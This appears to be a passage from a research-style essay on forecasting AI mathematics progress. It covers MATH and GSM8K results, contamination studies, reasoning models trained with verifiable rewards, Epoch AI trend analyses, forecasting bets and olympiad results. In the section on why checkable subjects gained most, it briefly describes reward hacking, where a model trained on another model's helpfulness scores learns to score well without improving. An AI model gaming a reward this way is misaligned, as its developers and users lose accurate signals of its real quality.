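All the models in the table used chain of thought. The prompt contained four problems with step-by-step solutions, and the model wrote out its own steps in the same style. This had lowered GPT-2's scores, but by 2022 it improved results. The table has no scores without chain of thought, so how much it contributed to the gain on MATH is unknown. It raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, an easier benchmark, by about 40 points, and scores on other tasks by 5 to 25 points, according to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks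 in 2023* (2022).

In majority voting, the model attempts the same problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and submits the most common final answer. The largest Minerva attempted each problem 64 times. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and no particular wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. Out of 64 attempts, about 19 will give the right answer and at most about six will give the most common wrong one, so the vote almost always succeeds, although a single attempt usually fails. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer is more common than the right one and the vote will usually pick it.

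Voting over 64 attempts takes 64 times as much computation per answer, and adding more attempts helps little. On MATH, 64 attempts gave 97% of the accuracy that voting could reach with many more. For the 62-billion-parameter model, at least one of 256 attempts ended in the right answer on 84.5% of problems. Some of those were lucky guesses, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the share with sound reasoning was at least 68%. The model could therefore often produce a correct solution without being able to identify it among its failed attempts.

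OpenAI researchers had already worked on that problem. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. Even the largest models of the time did badly on them. The researchers trained a second model, a verifier, to judge candidate solutions. Their system generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier ranked highest. The paper came out two months after Steinhardt's contest opened.

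Part of the 2022 gain was also public knowledge. OpenAI's davinci-002, which anyone could use, scored 19.1% when tested under the same conditions as Minerva, without Google's extra training. That was nearly three times the best published result and well above the forecast of 12.7%.

None of Minerva's ingredients was a deep discovery, but forecasters could not have looked up most of them in August 2021. They could have noticed, though, that only a few models and methods had been tested on MATH. A reader of Steinhardt's first review made this point in the comments and said the forecasts should therefore have been much wider. He mentioned LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters could have made that comparison in 2021, although he offered it only after the result was known.

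### The second round of forecasts

After the first review, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group making his own forecast for June 2023, and published the reasoning. Continuing the past rate of 2.9 points a month would have given 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early gain, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He reached the same number by considering possible improvements, such as better ways of choosing among answers, more training text and better prompts. He put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%. His final median was 73%, after a small adjustment towards the Metaculus community's 74%. Hypermind's forecasters were at 64.1%.

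The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. In his second review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself on MATH and MMLU combined. He ranked Hypermind last, behind the experts and superforecasters of the XPT, a 2022 tournament on existential risks. On MATH alone he judged Hypermind the best, because its forecast was narrower and still included the result. On MMLU the result of 86.4% was far outside Hypermind's range, for the second year in a row.

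Two rounds on two benchmarks are a small sample, and the Metaculus forecasts weren't all good. Having just seen a huge gain, the community raised its median for June 2023 to 76.3%, with the middle half of its probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The outcome fell just below that range. The community's July 2022 medians for 2024 and 2025 were too low again, at 83% and 88%.

The 2023 record came from GPT-4 after extra training on mathematics. Steinhardt guessed that about 8 points of the gain came from training on step-by-step solutions, 9 from a larger model with a better balance of size and text, and 2 from more text overall, while using less mathematical text than Minerva lost 1 point. Unlike the Minerva table, this breakdown doesn't rest on controlled comparisons. He had foreseen most of these causes but had forgotten that new models are usually trained on more data as well as being bigger.

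The resolution criteria also lowered the score that counted. The same GPT-4 project had a better method than majority voting for choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but its training used data that the rules excluded. In August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running code. One of the dataset's creators objected that this shouldn't count, since the students had worked without calculators and a program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possibilities. The Metaculus question had no rule against running code, which made a difference of about 15 points.

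### Whether models had seen the answers

The problems in MATH and GSM8K are public, so they or close copies can end up in a model's training text. Such contamination would mean that rising scores partly measure memorization.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked in three ways whether Minerva had memorized its solutions. They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the model's votes agreed most and searched for them in the mathematical web pages, but found no match. They also changed the wording or numbers of 20 problems and found no clear preference for the originals. Twenty problems is a small sample, but an effect large enough to explain a jump from 7% to 50% should have been visible. Finally, they excluded all solutions that resembled the official ones, and the score barely changed. When they read the solutions, however, they found that about 8% of the correct answers they checked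 rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, as did 30% at the highest difficulty.

In a larger test, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept them private. They tried to match GSM8K's difficulty, and human solvers did about equally well on both sets. People who saw four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

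Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, called GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new set but still got more than half of it right.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had memorised some of the problems, but the link was modest. One family of models had a few GSM8K problems in its training text and showed hardly any drop, so contamination doesn't always inflate a score. Developers can also inflate a score without contamination, by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

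Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reached a harsher conclusion in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered most models' scores, noticeably for several small models and negligibly for GPT-4o. Scores also varied from one set of 100 problems to the next, by more than 12 points for one small model. They took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But a solver who gets one problem in five wrong at random would show a spread of that size across 50 sets, so the variation is weak evidence for their conclusion.

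Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They added a clause to each problem that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. One small model's score fell by more than 65%, and the drop was significant even for o1-preview, OpenAI's newest reasoning model at the time. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause didn't generally help. The models may have made this mistake because school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a solver used to them will look for a way to use every one. If so, their skill was still narrower than the scores suggested.

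Memorisation explains a few points of some weaker models' GSM8K scores and very little of the best models' scores. It may have affected MATH more. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers altered the numbers in MATH problems and found signs of substantial contamination even in leading models. The MATH scores of 2024 and 2025 may therefore be somewhat inflated.

Models also kept improving on newer contests, whose problems are less likely to have been in their training data. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that Grok 4, a 2025 model, outperformed other models on recent American school contests of medium to high difficulty. These included the 2025 edition of the AIME, one of the contests from which MATH took its hardest problems. *MathNet* (2026) contains 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5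 69.3%. Those problems span two decades, so the models may have been trained on some of them. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems solved all six problems of the July 2026 olympiad, scoring 42 out of 42. Those problems were new, so the systems could hardly have been trained on them.

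## Reasoning models of 2024: the effect of a new training method

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and released an early version, o1-preview. The full model scored 94.8% on MATH, which left little room to measure further improvement, so OpenAI used a harder contest, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), as its main test of mathematics. The AIME is for secondary-school students who have done well in an earlier national contest. It has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the answers.

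OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, a general model that the company had released four months earlier. On the AIME problems of 2024 they scored as follows:

| Model | One answer per problem | Majority vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

o1 reached 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15, when it generated 1,000 solutions to each problem and a learned scoring function ranked them. That score would put a student among the top 500 in the United States.

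A vote over 64 GPT-4o answers scored less than a fifth of what o1 scored with one answer, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain. But one o1 answer takes far more computation than one from GPT-4o, because o1 first works through a long chain of thought, and OpenAI ran it at the highest setting. The table therefore shows the combined effect of new training and longer answers.

GPT-4o's score with one answer per problem is also a low baseline for measuring o1's gain. On MATH, that score was 60.3%, 34 points below o1's, but other systems had already scored much higher than GPT-4o by June 2024.

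### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

OpenAI didn't publish its method in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so four months later, when it released a comparable model, R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe training in which the model learns from its own attempts instead of from solutions written by people. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an answer that a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the procedure is:

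1. The model writes 16 different solutions to the problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It ignores the reasoning. Another reward encourages the model to keep its reasoning and its answer in the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely. Built-in limits keep the model from changing too much at once.
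5. The process starts again with new problems.

The comparison in step 3 gives each solution a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

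DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental version, for 10,400 steps. Each step covered 32 problems with 16 solutions per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. The model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

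At step 8,200 of that run, both the score and the length of the solutions jumped because the researchers had just doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Someone who saw only the curve might have mistaken this jump for a new ability.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the public version of R1, DeepSeek added example solutions and further rounds of training. This version scored 79.8% on the same problems, so most of the gain in mathematics had come from the simple procedure used to train R1-Zero.

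### What a tenfold increase in computation buys

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought or by making more attempts. OpenAI published two charts, one for training compute and one for test-time compute, in which o1's AIME score rises smoothly with the logarithm of compute. If the lines are straight, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which is the log-linear pattern Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed for model size.

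The charts have no scale for computation, but the voting results allow an estimate of the gain from one use of it, generating more answers per problem. Going from 1 answer to 64 raised o1's score by 8.9 points. A 64-fold increase equals about 1.8 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase added about 4.9 points, or roughly three-quarters of a problem on a 15-problem exam. If this trend held, o1 would score 79% with 10 answers, 84% with 100 and 89% with 1,000. The first gain of about five points would take 9 extra answers per problem, the second another 90 and the third another 900.

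Two scores aren't enough to show that the line is straight, and it has to flatten before 100%. The learned scoring function got 93% by choosing among 1,000 answers, while the line predicts 89% for a vote among that many, so choosing better among the same answers can raise the score as much as producing more of them.

Additional attempts raise scores more when something can check each one. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. The contest allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model would have scored 156 points on average if these had been chosen at random from its attempts, and a selection strategy raised that to 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's marking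 identified the programs that worked.

A forecaster who extrapolated from voting in the summer of 2024 could have failed to foresee o1's score. Voting gave GPT-4o about 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in the number of answers. At that rate, it would have needed around 10²⁹ answers to each problem to reach o1's 74.4%. Like the estimate of 10³⁵ parameters for MATH, this figure is based on the returns to an old method and is almost no help in predicting what a new one will do.

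### Whether the trend broke

We can't tell from AIME scores whether skill jumped, because the rise from 9% to 74% covers the steep part of the S-curve, where scores climb quickly even if skill improves steadily. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is better suited to this question because it combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which steady progress should look like a straight line.

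Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models before reasoning models took over and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. On the day o1-preview came out, the second line is 4.7 points above the first, a modest jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The faster pace mattered more, because by 9 June 2026 the best score was 162.5, while the old line would have reached only about 144. That gap is almost three years of progress at the old rate.

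Hardly anyone could have seen this break in the index at the time. The two o1 models released in September 2024 scored 135.8 and 136.6, within the old trend's 90% prediction interval for that month, which ran from about 127 to 138. The full o1, released in December, scored 142.7, clearly above the interval. In this case, reasonably good evidence of a break came three months after the first sign.

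The two lines separate models by period as much as by method, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of four records and checks how well each curve predicts the following months. The records are the Capabilities Index, a mathematics index, a programming index called WeirdML, and the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%.

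On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. These lines show a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

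The timing suggests that reasoning models did not cause the whole change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the change in METR's measure to October. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, though that calculation used some older and very uncertain scores. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models on that trend lack built-in chains of thought. Better training data or more reinforcement learning of other kinds may have contributed, but nobody has separated these causes.

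*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic doubt about whether the scales are meaningful. It argues that the 2024 acceleration in both measures may be a shared artefact, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind and equal steps on the index depend on the statistical model behind it. This is a good reason not to treat the two measures as independent confirmation, but it doesn't explain away o1's results on AIME, where the problems and the marking stayed the same.

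One can also argue that o1 did not break the longer trend. Every method eventually gives smaller returns, so a trend stays steady only if developers keep finding new methods. Mathematical text and voting kept it steady in 2022, and training on step-by-step solutions did so in 2023. On this view, o1's training was the next method in the series, and a forecaster should extend the long trend without knowing which method comes next. The MATH record supports this view, because the S-curve with constant progress that ends at 94.8% also fits the scores of 2023 and 2024.

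Epoch AI's tests are evidence against the view that progress has been steady since 2023, because a single line predicted worse on three measures. The tests don't show whether earlier methods caused similar breaks, because there is little data from before then. The present evidence best supports the view that progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady at the new pace.

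That pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and laboratories will no longer be able to multiply their spending on it so quickly. Epoch AI's index showed no clear slowdown up to June 2026.

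### What the base model could already do

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, one that has been through the first stage of training only. If the base model can already solve most of the problems occasionally, the new training may add reliability without adding ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on:

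| Stage | Right with one attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the score with one attempt per problem and slightly lowered the score with 256. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model find its good solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports the same pattern, with more problems lost than gained.

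Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Someone who picked random numbers from 0 to 999 would have a 64% chance of answering an AIME problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six such problems with a clear verdict. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is practically impossible.

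Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied with a larger check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, and used another language model as the judge. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The judge was derived from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have favoured solutions in the style of a reasoning model, though the researchers confirmed its reliability with manual checks.

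Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can also improve its reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest do so 10% of the time. Then 69% of the rewarded solutions use sound reasoning, so training on them makes it more common.

Other replies rely on problems that the base model never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem in a family of artificial puzzles, even with 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all the test puzzles. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked mathematics problems that a model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the totals hid the gains. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning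 Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the results could be reconciled if training first raises the probability of solutions that are already likely, and starts to raise that of unlikely ones only if it continues long enough.

The distinction between reliability and ability also fails for long solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues this from how errors accumulate, as in long multiplication. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 200-step solution less than once in a billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 13% of the time. The model can now solve a problem that it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

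Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. Their measurements are useful for forecasting whichever side is right. If a model solves far more problems in many attempts than in one, it has successes for reinforcement learning to build on. Minerva already showed this pattern on MATH in 2022.

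### Why checkable subjects gained most

The training needs a quick, reliable way to check millions of attempts. Guo and colleagues used final answers in mathematics, test cases in programming, and multiple-choice questions in science. They excluded mathematical proofs because proofs were hard to check. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each test took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model.

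Writing tasks have no answer key, so DeepSeek used another model to score responses for helpfulness. A model trained this way can learn to produce responses that score well without being better, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek limited the risk by using these scores only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage.

The company's results at each stage show that the gains were uneven across tasks. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score of a preliminary version of R1 from 59% to 74%. The same stage added only 6 points on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of responses to ordinary requests, and lowered the score on a similar test by 4 points. The final stage, which included the helpfulness scores, raised the AlpacaEval score from 62% to 88% but the AIME score by less than 2 points.

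Some of o1's skill carried over to other subjects. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported gains over GPT-4o of 33 points in physics, 24 in chemistry and 8 in biology. The gains probably differed because physics questions require more calculation and biology questions more recall. People comparing responses preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

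Reasoning training does not always produce large gains on tasks that can be checked automatically. In 2024 ARC Prize found that o1 scored only modestly on its benchmark of visual puzzles, which have definite answers, despite the model's large gain on AIME. WeirdML, the measure without a visible speed-up, consists of programming tasks for which the model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories had not aimed their training at such conditions. It also warns that the acceleration on the other three measures may not extend to work that is hard to check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the effect of the training depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do.

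However, the set of tasks that can be checked automatically can grow. In the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepSeek had no such check for ordinary written proofs. Six months after R1's release, models were writing proofs good enough for an olympiad gold medal.

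## The olympiad gold medal: bets, tournament forecasts and results

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest in written proofs. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Markers score each solution from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but Epoch AI explains that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. A program therefore can't grade the solutions by checking them against an answer key, as it can on the AIME.

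The jury sets the medal cutoffs after marking. Under the rules described in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), about half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The gold cutoff was 24 points in 2021 and 35 in 2025, according to the IMO's *Results*.

### From silver to full marks

| Year | System | Score | Who marked the proofs |
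|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | No official marking of AI entries yet |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Former IMO medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers |
| 2026 | Four models in an investor's private test | 42 | AI agents |

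The 2024 systems were specialized. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 writes geometry proofs in its own language. Experts had to translate the problems into these languages, and the computation took two to three days, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4. The two problems they didn't solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together the systems scored 28 points, which was one short of gold in 2024 but would have won gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021.

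Almost no student solved problem 6 that year. Contestants had to prove that any function with a certain property also has a second one. People prove general facts about such functions and build on them, but AlphaProof repeatedly applied the given property in a long case-by-case argument. Epoch AI accepted the proof but doubted that this approach would help with most interesting problems.

In 2025 language models did better than the specialist systems had. Gemini Deep Think worked from the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. It explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. Google had trained it on theorem-proving data, given it access to a collection of good solutions and added general hints on olympiad problems to its instructions. The coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students'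 proofs but did not examine the system or how Google had run it.

OpenAI arranged its own marking. In an announcement quoted by Willison, a software developer, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and that three former medallists marked each solution. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the company said that its model used only general-purpose techniques and was not designed specifically for the olympiad.

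Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which gave them 35 points, the gold cutoff. That was also the most common score among the students. According to official figures quoted in the discussion thread *Maxproof* (ilreb, 2026), 46 of the 630 contestants scored exactly 35 and 26 scored higher. The jury could therefore award either 72 gold medals or 26. The target was a sixth of that year's 321 medals, or about 53, so 72 was closer. If ten of the tied students had each scored one more point on problem 6, a higher cutoff would have come closer to the target, and the same AI proofs would have been worth silver.

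A year later two Chinese systems got full marks, the news agency AFP reported. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, had a fixed time to submit solutions and could not help their systems. Only 7 of the 666 students matched the score. RedNote, a social media company, entered the lightest model of a new family, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). But DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) notes that a variant of that model earned the score, running inside purpose-built software that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. OpenAI's model had no tools in 2025, so its result is not strictly comparable with RedNote's.

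Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers, including those from Anthropic's own model.

Cheap models had also reached gold-medal level by then. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a blind-marked test of eight models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose parameters anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the 2026 gold cutoff. The run cost 12 cents, about 1/140 of the cost of running Claude Fable 5.

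### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 olympiad, expected AI to improve fast but fairly continuously, so that trends and early economic effects would give warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, expected more abrupt progress and trusted trends less. They had trouble finding a question that would test these views in time. For example, Christiano was willing to bet on a period of very rapid economic growth before 2045, but anyone who bet against him might not have been able to collect until shortly before the end of the world.

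The question of an olympiad gold would be settled sooner. In a November 2021 exchange, Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI system would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano turned the exchange into a public pair of forecasts in 2022. The developers had to build the system before the contest, and it had to work within time limits. These conditions would have ruled out Google's 2024 entry even if it had scored the one more point it needed for gold.

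They measured the stakes in bits, where each bit is a factor of two:

bits won = log₂(winner's probability for the outcome ÷ loser's probability for it)

Yudkowsky would win log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit if there was a gold, and Christiano would win log₂(92 ÷ 84) = 0.13 bits if four contests passed without one. An observer who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there was none. The rule is fair in the sense that each expected, by his own probability, to come out slightly ahead, Christiano by 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky by 0.05.

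Christiano had raised his forecast from a lower first guess after looking up past problems and cutoffs, because some years have several easy problems and an AI system would get four tries. He put the chance of silver or bronze at perhaps 20%, and the chance of solving a contest's hardest problem below 4%.

Other people were much more confident. On the prediction market Manifold, an early trader found the price at 58% and bet it down to 40%. A former jury member of a similar contest argued that ordinary algebra software could already solve most olympiad geometry problems once someone translated them, so winning gold might require solving only two or three more problems of moderate difficulty.

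After OpenAI's announcement in July 2025 the market rose to 93%. It later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation.

The result is weak evidence on whether progress is abrupt or continuous, because steady progress that was faster than Christiano assumed would also have produced a gold. He had written beforehand that he would change his mind less if the gold came without the hardest problem, and that problem went unsolved. He had also warned that neither of them had studied the question carefully, so an observer could reasonably update by much less than one bit.

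### The tournament of 2022

The XPT collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters in the same year. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the institute that ran the tournament, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests: MATH, the exam benchmark MMLU, the long-text reading benchmark QuALITY, and the olympiad. Models did significantly better on the first three than the forecasters had expected. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

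The log score turns each of these probabilities into a penalty. In bits, the penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a probability of 100%, one bit for 50%, and one more bit for each further halving.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Penalty | Domain experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
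| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

On the olympiad alone, the experts did better by 1.9 bits because their probability was 3.7 times as high. An observer who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI would, after the gold medal, raise the experts' probability of being the better guide from 50% to 79%, a real shift but far from proof.

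One surprise can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, either. Someone who correctly gives each of 43 independent events a 2.3% chance still has a 63% chance of seeing at least one happen. Whenever such an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 8.6% scores about 0.1 bits worse than one who said 2.3%, so twenty such non-events would cancel the advantage the experts gained from their higher forecast on the olympiad.

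The superforecasters gave lower probabilities on all four AI questions. The total difference is 6 bits, or odds of about 64 to 1, if the outcomes were independent. But the same improvement in language models drove all four, so the evidence is well below 64 to 1.

Across the resolved questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy, and the gaps between groups were not statistically significant. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts) a kilogram in 2024, but the price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million (superforecasters) and 0.60 million (experts). Expecting every technology to advance faster would have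 made a group's AI forecasts more accurate but its climate forecasts less accurate.

The individual participants comfortably beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but even it showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. They would have been little help with the olympiad, because in 2022 there was no series of AI olympiad scores to extend, and the no-change rule would have predicted no gold medal.

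The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on existential risk deserved more trust. Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with those views, so the olympiad result doesn't show whose forecasts of catastrophe are more reliable.

### From failed proofs to gold in four months

Only months before the gold, language models wrote very poor proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested leading models on the March 2025 problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO and is comparably difficult. Students qualify for the USAMO through contests such as the AIME, on which reasoning models already did well. Even in the paper's late-April version, the best model averaged less than 25% on the USAMO problems. The proofs contained flawed logic and unjustified assumptions, and the models showed little creativity.

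Rewards for correct final answers help to explain the gap between the two contests. These rewards do not penalise a hole in the argument, which would lose most of the points in an olympiad.

The improvement by July came partly from training. Google used new reinforcement learning techniques for multi-step reasoning and proofs, and OpenAI credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Outsiders also could not test the models that won gold. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same IMO problems, against 83% for the two experimental models. A forecaster who relied on public models would have greatly underestimated what the laboratories' models could do, even in the week of the contest.

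Extra computation may account for much of the difference. MathArena already had each public model write 32 solutions to a problem and judge them against one another in a knockout, and reported that this raised scores significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, came close to full credit on two problems it did not solve. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported getting gold-level proofs from the same model by using a better procedure, without further training. If so, the spring models had more ability than their USAMO scores suggested.

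Public models caught up within a year. On MathArena's test using the USAMO of March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to Enterprise DNA. A jury of three AI models marked the proofs, to limit the effect of models overrating their own work. A year earlier, the best models had scored near zero on the same contest.

### How much the gold medal revealed

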